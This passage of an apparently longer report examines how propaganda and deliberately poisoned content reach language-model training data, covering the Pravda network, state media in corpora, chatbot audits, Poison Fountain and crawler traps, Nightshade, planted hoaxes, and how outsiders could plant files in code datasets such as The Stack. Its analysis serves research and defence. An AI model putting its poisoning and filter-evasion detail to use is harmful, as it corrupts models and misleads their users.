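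The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded from this mismatch that the network was probably trying to reach AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". At a Moscow conference in January 2025, the American propagandist John Mark Dougan said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists have discussed the idea, but not that this network's operators intended it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor might therefore publish millions of unread articles to keep its funding, even if it wasn't trying to reach AI models.

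DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the entire Common Crawl archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The English site gives crawlers a list of its pages, and DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

Journalists may have contributed to that. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, told Marchl and colleagues that articles exposing the network could push its sites up in search results, because search engines rank sites partly by the links to them. Common Crawl's scores also depend on links, so the same articles may lead it to crawl those sites more often.

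These figures do not show what fraction of the network's output the crawler collects, because the 40,000 pages are from the English-language site, while the 6.3 million articles are from the whole network. DFRLab found that the English site's list of published pages was growing much faster than the number of archived ones.

DFRLab considers it almost certain that the archived pages will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. However, its evidence on Pravda covers only the crawl, and there seems to be no published count of how many pages remain after a developer filters the data.

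Pravda's claims can also reach a training set through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors cited Pravda sites as sources. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still collect those Wikipedia articles.

### Text that a model could reproduce

DFRLab also tested whether a finished model had learned propaganda from the web. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. A base model has had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so DFRLab had to use other material.

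| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| An RT article from January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages with no article text | Not reproduced |
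| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Some reproduced almost word for word |

The article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model could reproduce it because Common Crawl had saved it so often. Deduplication should remove such copies, but not every developer deduplicates across crawls. FineWeb, for example, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that the crawler saves in ten months can appear ten times. Other sites may also have reprinted the article.

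Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian campaign known for imitating Western news sites. DFRLab is right that getting into Common Crawl does not guarantee getting into a model, but the failed test it bases this on adds little support. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

Google's threat researchers use the name Glassbridge for a group of Chinese public relations firms that pass state media off as independent news. Their sites load each article with a script in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it saved empty pages. The firms presumably wanted modern-looking websites and did not intend to keep their propaganda out of the crawl.

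Press releases on the same sites were part of the ordinary page text. One came from CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, and promoted a documentary about the Iraq War while President Biden was hosting a summit on democracy in 2023. The model reproduced it almost word for word. It also gave correct phone numbers and addresses from other companies' announcements. A press release usually appears on many sites at once, which may be why the model memorised this one. The model did not necessarily learn it from the Glassbridge copy.

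These tests show that some propaganda got through Meta's filters and that the model learned its wording. The researchers had to supply the article's opening first, so we don't know from these tests whether the model would repeat the biolab claim to someone who simply asked about it. In the poisoning experiments, later training on clean data weakened or removed several of the planted behaviours, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can remove harmful content once a model has learned it is too strong.

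### Six studies of state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines whether state media changes models' output about governments. It reports six studies, mostly about China.

The first study searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public multilingual training set that draws on Common Crawl, by comparing five-word sequences in its Chinese documents with text from media that the Chinese state coordinates. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was much higher, up to 24%, among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

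Many of the matching documents probably come from sites the government does not run. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same official phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who blocked only official sites would miss these copies.

To test whether developers had removed such text before training, the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, which matched or exceeded the rate for phrases from general web text. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the phrases, but it cannot show which pages the phrases came from.

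The third study provides the causal evidence because it is the only one in which the team changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 documents of state-scripted media, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese, where 50% would have meant no difference. In an example from the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the original model called China an autocracy, while the version with extra training on state media called it a democratic country.

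State media accounts for only part of the shift. For comparison, the team trained other copies on state-controlled articles without an official script and on general Chinese web text. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page that accompanies the study, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, with scripted media having the largest effect. The effect specific to scripted media is the difference between its result and that of general web text, so it is smaller than the rise from 50% to 80%.

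The researchers also warn that documents added later in training influence a model more than earlier ones. They added their 6,400 documents at the end, so the experiment does not show how many documents would have the same effect when mixed into a full pretraining run. The change spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

The remaining three studies tested commercial models. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and in 75.3% of comparisons they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China. A separate test with real users' questions showed the same pattern, as did questions about Russia and North Korea. The final study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The team measured media freedom with the World Press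 Freedom Index (Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). In countries with low scores, questions in the local language produced answers more favourable to the government than the same questions in English, while the language made little difference in countries with high scores.

The models in the original article are now old, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones and found the same patterns. The updated international study used GPT-5.5 and covered 38 countries.

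These audits show that the language of a question affects the answer, because the researchers asked the same question in each language. They do not show that state media in the training data causes the effect, which could also come from differences in post-training between languages. The link between press freedom and favourable answers is a correlation. Good Authority acknowledges that no single study proves the whole argument, which rests on all six together.

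Missing text could also explain part of the correlation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that a government alters training data whenever it influences how people and news outlets communicate. In a country without a free press, the web contains less criticism of the government and more praise. Filtering out state media would remove some of the praise without restoring the criticism.

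The researchers have no evidence that governments tried to influence models in the past. Most older state media was written for people, so it is not planted content. It still affects the models, which gives governments that learn this another reason to control what appears online.

### How opt-outs changed the mix

The Chinese studies cover one government in detail, while Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media from around the world in the English corpus FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They matched page addresses to a list of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. All of these articles had already passed the corpora's filters.

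The researchers used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to divide the outlets into controlled and editorially independent ones. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by state media's share of all pages gives the controlled outlets' share of all pages, which does not suggest a flood of propaganda.

| Share of pages in English FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
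|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

The share from controlled outlets grew little overall, while independent outlets nearly disappeared. The controlled share was about twice as high in early 2017, when state media reached 0.6% of all pages and controlled outlets supplied about 60% of the state media pages.

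Li and colleagues describe two sudden changes. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. In late 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The researchers think the second change probably happened because publishers had opted out of web crawling. They infer this from the page counts, but changes in how the crawler chose pages could also have contributed.

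Publishers have good reasons to opt out of crawling, including wanting to be paid for their work. But their decisions also change what remains in the public crawl, because many independent newsrooms ask crawlers to stay away while the Pravda network invites them in. Large companies can license news archives to fill the gap, but developers who rely on free data, including many who make open models, often cannot.

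The 93% figure depends partly on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. The controlled group also includes Al Jazeera. The ratings describe who controls an outlet, not whether its articles are true.

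FineWeb contains 8.26 million English pages from Russian-controlled outlets, while the unfiltered crawl contains about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network. Removing the pages that FineWeb repeats across crawls would cut the researchers' whole collection from 118 million articles to 58 million. Even if half of the Russian pages are repeats, they still outnumber the Pravda pages by about a hundred to one. Established Russian outlets have probably mattered far more for training so far than the Pravda network, which gets most of the attention.

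State media makes up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. In FineWeb-2, it supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. It also supplies 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those come from outlets that are independent of government control. In Khmer, state media supplies 6.8% of pages, and 85% of those come from government-controlled outlets.

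For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The studies used different training sets, which may explain some of the gap. They also used different methods. Li and colleagues matched web addresses, while Waight and colleagues matched wording. Only matching wording counts reposts on ordinary sites, so the gap is what one would expect if official text spreads widely beyond official domains.

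### Why chatbot audits do not settle the question

Much of the public concern about propaganda in AI comes from tests of chatbots. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, it asked each chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question meant to draw out misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in the rest.

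Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate a few weeks later. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from accounts in Manchester and Bern, repeating each question several times, which produced 416 answers. Five percent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight percent referred to Pravda sites, and most of those presented the claims as unverified or disputed.

The studies measured different things. A third of NewsGuard's prompts tried to get misinformation out of the chatbot, and NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure questions. But the 416 answers in their own study all come from 13 questions, and a different 13 could have given a different rate.

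The results of later audits differed almost as widely. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes a study by the British think tank Demos that used claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics that mainstream news had barely covered.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
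|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 | 450 | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026, typical users' questions about Russian claims | 1 | 20 | 15% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 | about 70% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. The highest rate comes from topics with almost no reliable coverage. This fits the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues prefer, which is that most references to Pravda result from data voids, subjects on which a search finds few good sources. In their test, almost all of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites were about narrow claims that mainstream outlets had not covered.

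The researchers treat data voids and deliberate grooming as competing explanations, but both can be true. A network that floods the web will have the most influence on subjects nobody else has written about, so successful grooming would produce the same pattern as data voids. They reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whereas a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure ones. That is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but it does not show that their pages have no effect.

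Neither study can show whether chatbots picked up false claims in training or through search, because both tested chatbots as the public uses them, and most could search the web. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit in March, so the chatbot had almost certainly found the article through search. The finding is easy to misread because NewsGuard's report first describes an attack on retrieved data but later explains the danger in terms of training data.

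NewsGuard's later work also suggests that Pravda may not be a special case. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims about all kinds of news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate is close to the one in the first audit, though the two are not strictly comparable because the models and questions had changed.

A better test of training would be to switch off web search and compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the Pravda pages. Waight and colleagues did something close to this with Chinese state media, but nobody appears to have done it with Pravda.

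### Press releases and paid influence

A company without its own network can pay a distribution service to put a press release on many news and business sites, where the text often appears unchanged. DFRLab's tests do not show what the clients paid, so the cost per memorised release can't be calculated from them.

Most press releases are ordinary advertising, but the services that distribute them also carry governments' messages, as the CGTN release shows. As with forum posts, deduplication limits the benefit of publishing many identical copies, unless the client pays for differently worded versions.

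*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that an Israel-funded think tank is publishing AI-written essays for chatbots to find. The essays are aimed at what chatbots retrieve when they search, but training crawlers can also collect them if they stay online.

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, include plans for news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites that look like Wikipedia, all meant to influence what people and chatbots treat as true.

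InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that one plan called for about 200,000 web pages for Germany and hundreds of edits a month. Such a reference site would have no independent volunteers to revert falsehoods. But it would lack Wikipedia's reputation, and its pages would not appear in the Wikipedia dumps that developers download.

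The leaked plans are evidence only of intent, and a contractor may promise more in a proposal than it can deliver. The agency did build at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites, but their hosting company later blocked them. Any copies that Common Crawl had already saved would remain in its archive.

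## Protest and test campaigns that plant false content

Opponents of AI often announce what they are trying to plant, and researchers and journalists who plant invented facts as a test usually explain afterwards what they did. This makes their material easier to trace than that of propaganda networks, which rarely admit what they are trying to plant.

Few opponents of AI seem to try data poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a specific action against AI. Of these, 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning, a count that excludes most posts about tools that alter images.

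### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that drew press attention in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted text and code to AI crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report in which someone inside the project claims that its members work for major American AI companies. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

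Suppose the beekeeper joins. When the site's server detects a crawler, it passes the request to Poison Fountain and sends the crawler the response, while human readers still get the article on wintering hives. The service generates a new document for each request, so a developer can't find its output by looking for copies of known text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 of these documents in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. It found errors in 68% of those checked, including invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. One sports report described a game by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The study found no errors in the rest, so much of the supposed poison may be harmless.

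The project depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved 14 of the project's documents, all from the developer's site. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

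Filters would not reliably remove the errors. The researchers ran the code through the filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Those filters check the form of code, not whether it works. But StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories, so someone would have to upload the poisoned code to a repository before it could reach a similar dataset.

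The hope that a small amount of poisoned text can damage a model comes partly from the 250-document result. In an essay in Stuff (2026), three Monash University academics write that 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of any size. The original experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and every poisoned document trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next. For the general damage such varied errors might cause, the poisoned share of the corpus is probably a better measure than the number of documents. Supplying even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 15 million documents of 1,000 tokens each.

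### Crawler traps

Other site owners mainly want to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. A crawler trap, or tarpit, serves crawlers generated pages that link endlessly to more generated pages. Nepenthes, a tarpit released in January 2025, also sends each page slowly. It generates the text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The resulting text makes sense for only a few words at a time.

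Gergely Nagy, a software developer, built a similar trap called Iocaine because AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth. He told Ars Technica, in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that it immediately cut bot traffic by about 94%. Iocaine is also meant to poison models, but site owners have good reason to install it for the drop in traffic alone.

Cloudflare, which provides security services for websites, offers its customers, including those who pay nothing, a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages. It presents the maze as a way to waste crawlers' computing resources. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that blocking a crawler can alert its operator.

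*Anti-AI in the Wild* describes a test of how long a trap can hold a crawler. The researchers crawled a local copy of Iocaine and an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. They stopped the Iocaine crawl at 1,500 requests, when 5,053 addresses were still waiting to be crawled.

Common Crawl has saved far more text from traps than from Poison Fountain. In the first half of 2026 it stored 495 distinct pages from the Nepenthes developer's maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap, and 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The table shows how much of several kinds of text passed the researchers' reconstructions of the filters for three public corpora.

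| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages saved by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text scores higher than ordinary crawl pages in two columns, mainly because it is in English and most of the crawl is not. A single formatting rule causes most of the removals, and it rejects accurate technical documentation even more often. The blogger's trap did much better than the other two, with 69.1% of its saved pages passing the FineWeb filters, but it served the same few pages under many addresses.

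The researchers then looked for Nepenthes pages in the released FineWeb corpus. They searched the parts drawn from two monthly crawls, which had saved 36 pages from the maze. They found one of those pages among more than 443 million documents. It includes the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". This is good evidence that a trap's output reached a real training set. Anyone who trained on that part of FineWeb may have trained on the page, but one page of nonsense is very unlikely to have changed a model. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

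### Altered images

Artists can use Nightshade, a tool that changes an image in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. Ben Zhao, one of its creators, told Communications of the ACM that an altered picture of a cat can have the features of a dog to a model. A model trained on enough such pictures would draw a dog when a user asks for a cat. Zhao wants to make training on unlicensed images so risky that companies pay for them or leave them alone. A related tool, Glaze, protects an artist's style from imitation.

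People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild*. The download count does not show how many altered images they posted, or how many of those a developer collected. Nightshade's creators found that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, for one prompt. Artists who each alter their own work will spread their images over many subjects, so the total number posted matters less than the number for any one subject.

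Later research found that such protections weaken when a developer adapts to them or processes the images first, for example by enlarging them. Once someone has copied a picture, the artist can't update the protection in that copy, and a developer can try new countermeasures on it for years. There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model.

### The story about President Trump

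In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that posts absurd claims in the hope that AI models will repeat them. In the group's version, Vice President Vance had bitten the president after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the bite would give him superpowers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it started in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

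The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is almost certainly wrong to attribute the answer to poisoned training. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that the feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), this answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

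The dates also point to retrieval. The invented death supposedly happened on 7 June, and news sites reported the answer on 25 June. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eighteen days is almost certainly too short for one of those companies to release a model that had learned the story and for DuckDuckGo to adopt it. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it quickly fixed the result, which it could do without retraining a model.

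The same is probably true of Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, an invented cat who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Wilkowski reports in *AI poisoning* (2026) that in February, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, still described the cat as real.

The group's posts could still reach future models, since Reddit licenses its content for training. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". A developer who receives the posts with the group's name attached can exclude them all with one rule. Copies on other sites, such as the WKNA49 article, would be harder to exclude because they might not mention the group.

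### Invented facts as tests

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show her students where language models get their information. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann reports that Osmanovic Thunström's team uploaded two fake studies of "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes, in 2024. The studies appeared on a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed. Osmanovic Thunström also mentioned the disease in a few blogs.

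Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had left obvious clues. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", the methods section states that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the claim anyway. When she described the symptoms without naming the disease, a chatbot would suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before bixonimania.

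The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat a medical claim as real even when its source is a joke. It is much weaker evidence that the planted content entered training data. Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around Common Crawl, but she doubted that the preprints would get into any model. She then noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up both the blogs and the preprints, which suggests that they found them through web search. She also mentions that chatbots take real-time information from the internet. She doesn't describe repeating the questions with search turned off, which could have shown whether the answers came from training or search.

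News coverage of the hoax has spread the made-up word widely, so a future model may learn it from articles that explain that it is fake. This makes the word less suitable for such a test than a made-up word would normally be.

The false version also spread beyond her control when a peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Both preprints have since been removed, but removing them does not correct the paper or delete copies that crawlers had already saved. Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm. Thomas Germain took a smaller risk with his hot dog ranking. He chose a trivial subject and, in a passage Schneier quotes, says he included real journalists only with their permission.

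### Arguments for and against poisoning as protest

Many protesters object that companies copied their words and pictures without asking. An opt-out works only if the crawler's operator respects it. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. A similar argument for Nightshade, based on copyright, is that altered images don't harm a company that pays for clean ones.

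Poison Fountain's members think that AI endangers humanity and that regulation can't stop a technology already available worldwide, so they want to damage the models directly. Their argument does not depend on copyright, and a licence fee would not satisfy them. Even someone who shares their fear of AI might doubt the method, since a model with subtle faults in its code is not obviously safer than one without them.

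The Monash academics compare poisoning to earlier sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that poisoning could count as civil disobedience if AI companies cause serious injustice with the state's approval. But Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act, and although Poison Fountain's campaign is public, each poisoned document works only if nobody recognises it. The academics add that poisoning may break American or British computer misuse laws, although its legal status is unclear.

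They also concede that poisoning could hurt the people it is supposed to help. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the movement hopes that models will become too frustrating to trust. But people tend to trust AI systems too much, so many would keep using a worse model and act on its mistakes. Protesters can reply that the companies bear some of the blame because they chose to train on text they hadn't checked, but bad advice could still harm patients.

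Xe Iaso, who makes a tool called Anubis that slows crawlers down, says poisoning doesn't work. In an interview relayed by The Decoder, Iaso compared it to urinating in the ocean and said that it uses more computing power than it saves. The known volumes of poisoned content are small enough to support the comparison. But the filter tests suggest that volume is the main obstacle, since filters miss most of the errors in the code. If the campaigns grew large enough to affect models, they would also do more harm to users. Some supporters argue that even failed poisoning is worthwhile because it makes unlicensed data more expensive to clean.

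Small developers would probably bear more of that expense than large ones, because many of them rely on free corpora such as FineWeb, where the Nepenthes page appeared. Traps can also catch crawlers that obey robots.txt, although their makers often say they target only crawlers that ignore it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that the Nepenthes site's robots.txt file leaves its maze open to crawlers. The Poison Fountain feed returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so a crawler that tries to comply receives no rules to follow.

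## Code repositories

Programmers publish code in repositories, project folders that also store a record of every change. GitHub hosts most of the public ones, and anyone with a free account can add one. The people who build code datasets copy millions of repositories directly, so their datasets contain few corrupted web pages such as Poison Fountain's.

AI developers train on the files people upload to GitHub and on the records of how other users respond to and change them. Suppose the beekeeper writes a program that logs hive temperatures and uploads it with a README, a file that explains what the program does. Other users can star the repository to show approval, fork it to make their own copy, open an issue to report a problem, or open a pull request to propose a change. Each saved change is called a commit and carries a short message from its author.

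### From GitHub to a training set

The Stack is the best-documented series of code datasets. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the second version, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. BigCode started with a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, and took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch.

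A program then looked for licences and applied each one to the files in its folder and subfolders. The team kept code with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse, and code with no licence at all. It dropped commercial code and copyleft code, whose licences restrict how others may share modified versions. These checks concern authors' rights and do not test whether the code is safe.

Deduplication matters more for code than for most text, because programmers constantly copy one another's files. The team compared files by the sequences of five tokens they contain, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

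J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of sequences in the two files. If each file has 1,000 distinct sequences and they share 900, the similarity is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. The team grouped files with an estimated similarity of at least 0.7 and kept one from each group. It preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, and broke ties by the latest commit.

Further rules removed automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files that were mostly encoded data. After a malware scan, the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model had 913 billion distinct tokens. Source files supplied 775 billion, pull requests 20 billion, issues 11 billion and documentation 1.6 billion. The documentation came from chosen websites and from the homepages of popular code libraries. Pull requests had to be approved or merged to be included. An issue with only one participant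 could stay if it was not unusually long.

*The Stack v3*, which Hugging Face released in 2026, is much larger. The company crawled GitHub directly and finished in August 2025, with 224 million repositories. The version prepared for training has about 4.9 trillion tokens of code from 173 million of them. Hugging Face skipped forks with fewer than five stars but set no minimum for other repositories, and the sample rows it displays come from repositories with no stars. This version leaves out issues, pull requests and separate documentation sites but keeps README files.

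When several files are near-copies, version 3 keeps the one with the most stars. It breaks ties by the most forks, then a permissive licence, then the oldest repository. The last rule is safer than the old preference for recent commits because it favours an original over a later copy.

Other developers follow a similar sequence, which *UltraData-Code* (2026) summarises as language detection, licence and metadata checks, removal of generated or sensitive content, and deduplication. They differ in the material they add. *OctoLong* (2026) lists 2.3 million samples of GitHub issues and pull-request discussions in its training mix. The pipeline in *MidTool* (2026) selects folders of documentation, tutorials and examples from repositories it has already accepted.

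Some recent datasets also include old versions of files and the changes between them. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the developers of Seed-Coder, a code model, used about 100 billion tokens of commit data. As with Wikipedia snapshots, a bad change stays in this data after a project's maintainers have reversed it. Chopra ran BigCode's deduplication script on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. The script kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before running the script raised this to 94%, with almost no extra computation. The Stack avoids the problem by taking only one version of each repository.

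### What an outsider controls

| What the outsider has | What happens under the rules of The Stack v3 |
|---|---|
| A new repository | The crawler takes it whatever its star count, and original files stay if they pass the filters |
| A fork | The crawler skips it below five stars, and deduplication usually removes files that match the original project's |
| An accepted contribution | It enters as part of the project's own files and benefits from the project's stars |
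| An abandoned account or name | The new owner can't change files already copied, but can supply files to a later crawl |
| A comment on an issue or pull request | The dataset leaves it out, though some others include such comments |

A new repository is the easiest of these to use. Nobody has to approve it, and any active public repository was likely to be on Hugging Face's crawl list, which drew on public records of GitHub activity and Software Heritage's list of repositories. About 77% of the crawled repositories have at least one file in the training version, although that version keeps only 14% of the full corpus by size. Nobody appears to have measured how likely a newly planted file is to be included, but the probability is probably far higher than the 0.13% estimated for a web comment.

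One repository can hold hundreds of files, so an outsider could probably match the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment with little effort. However, The Stack groups each repository's files into a single training example, so a model may learn less from 250 related files than from 250 documents scattered through its training.

Getting a contribution accepted is harder because a maintainer normally reads it first, but maintainers can be deceived. In 2024, programmers discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. A contributor had inserted it after spending years winning the maintainer's trust. The contributor was targeting computers that run xz, and there is no sign that anyone intended to influence a model. A similar change would still end up in any code dataset that included a copy of the project made before the change was discovered.

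Abandoned names are less useful to outsiders in code datasets than in image datasets. The Stack v3 contains the files themselves, and version 2 identifies each file by a hash of its contents, so a name's new owner can't swap a file that is already listed. For future crawls, someone who creates a repository under an abandoned name starts with no stars, while someone who gains control of the original account keeps the stars its projects already have. Documentation is more vulnerable because version 2 followed links to libraries' homepages, and a stranger can register a homepage's domain after it lapses.

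### The market in fake stars

Programmers often choose software by its GitHub stars, so there is a market for fake ones. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same repositories within a month of one another.

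The search flagged 6.0 million stars. The researchers then kept only repositories where fake stars had arrived in a large burst, which left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. Activity surged in 2024. That July, 16.7% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars in the month had fake-star campaigns of this kind.

The researchers cannot prove that any particular star is fake, but their method seems sound. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

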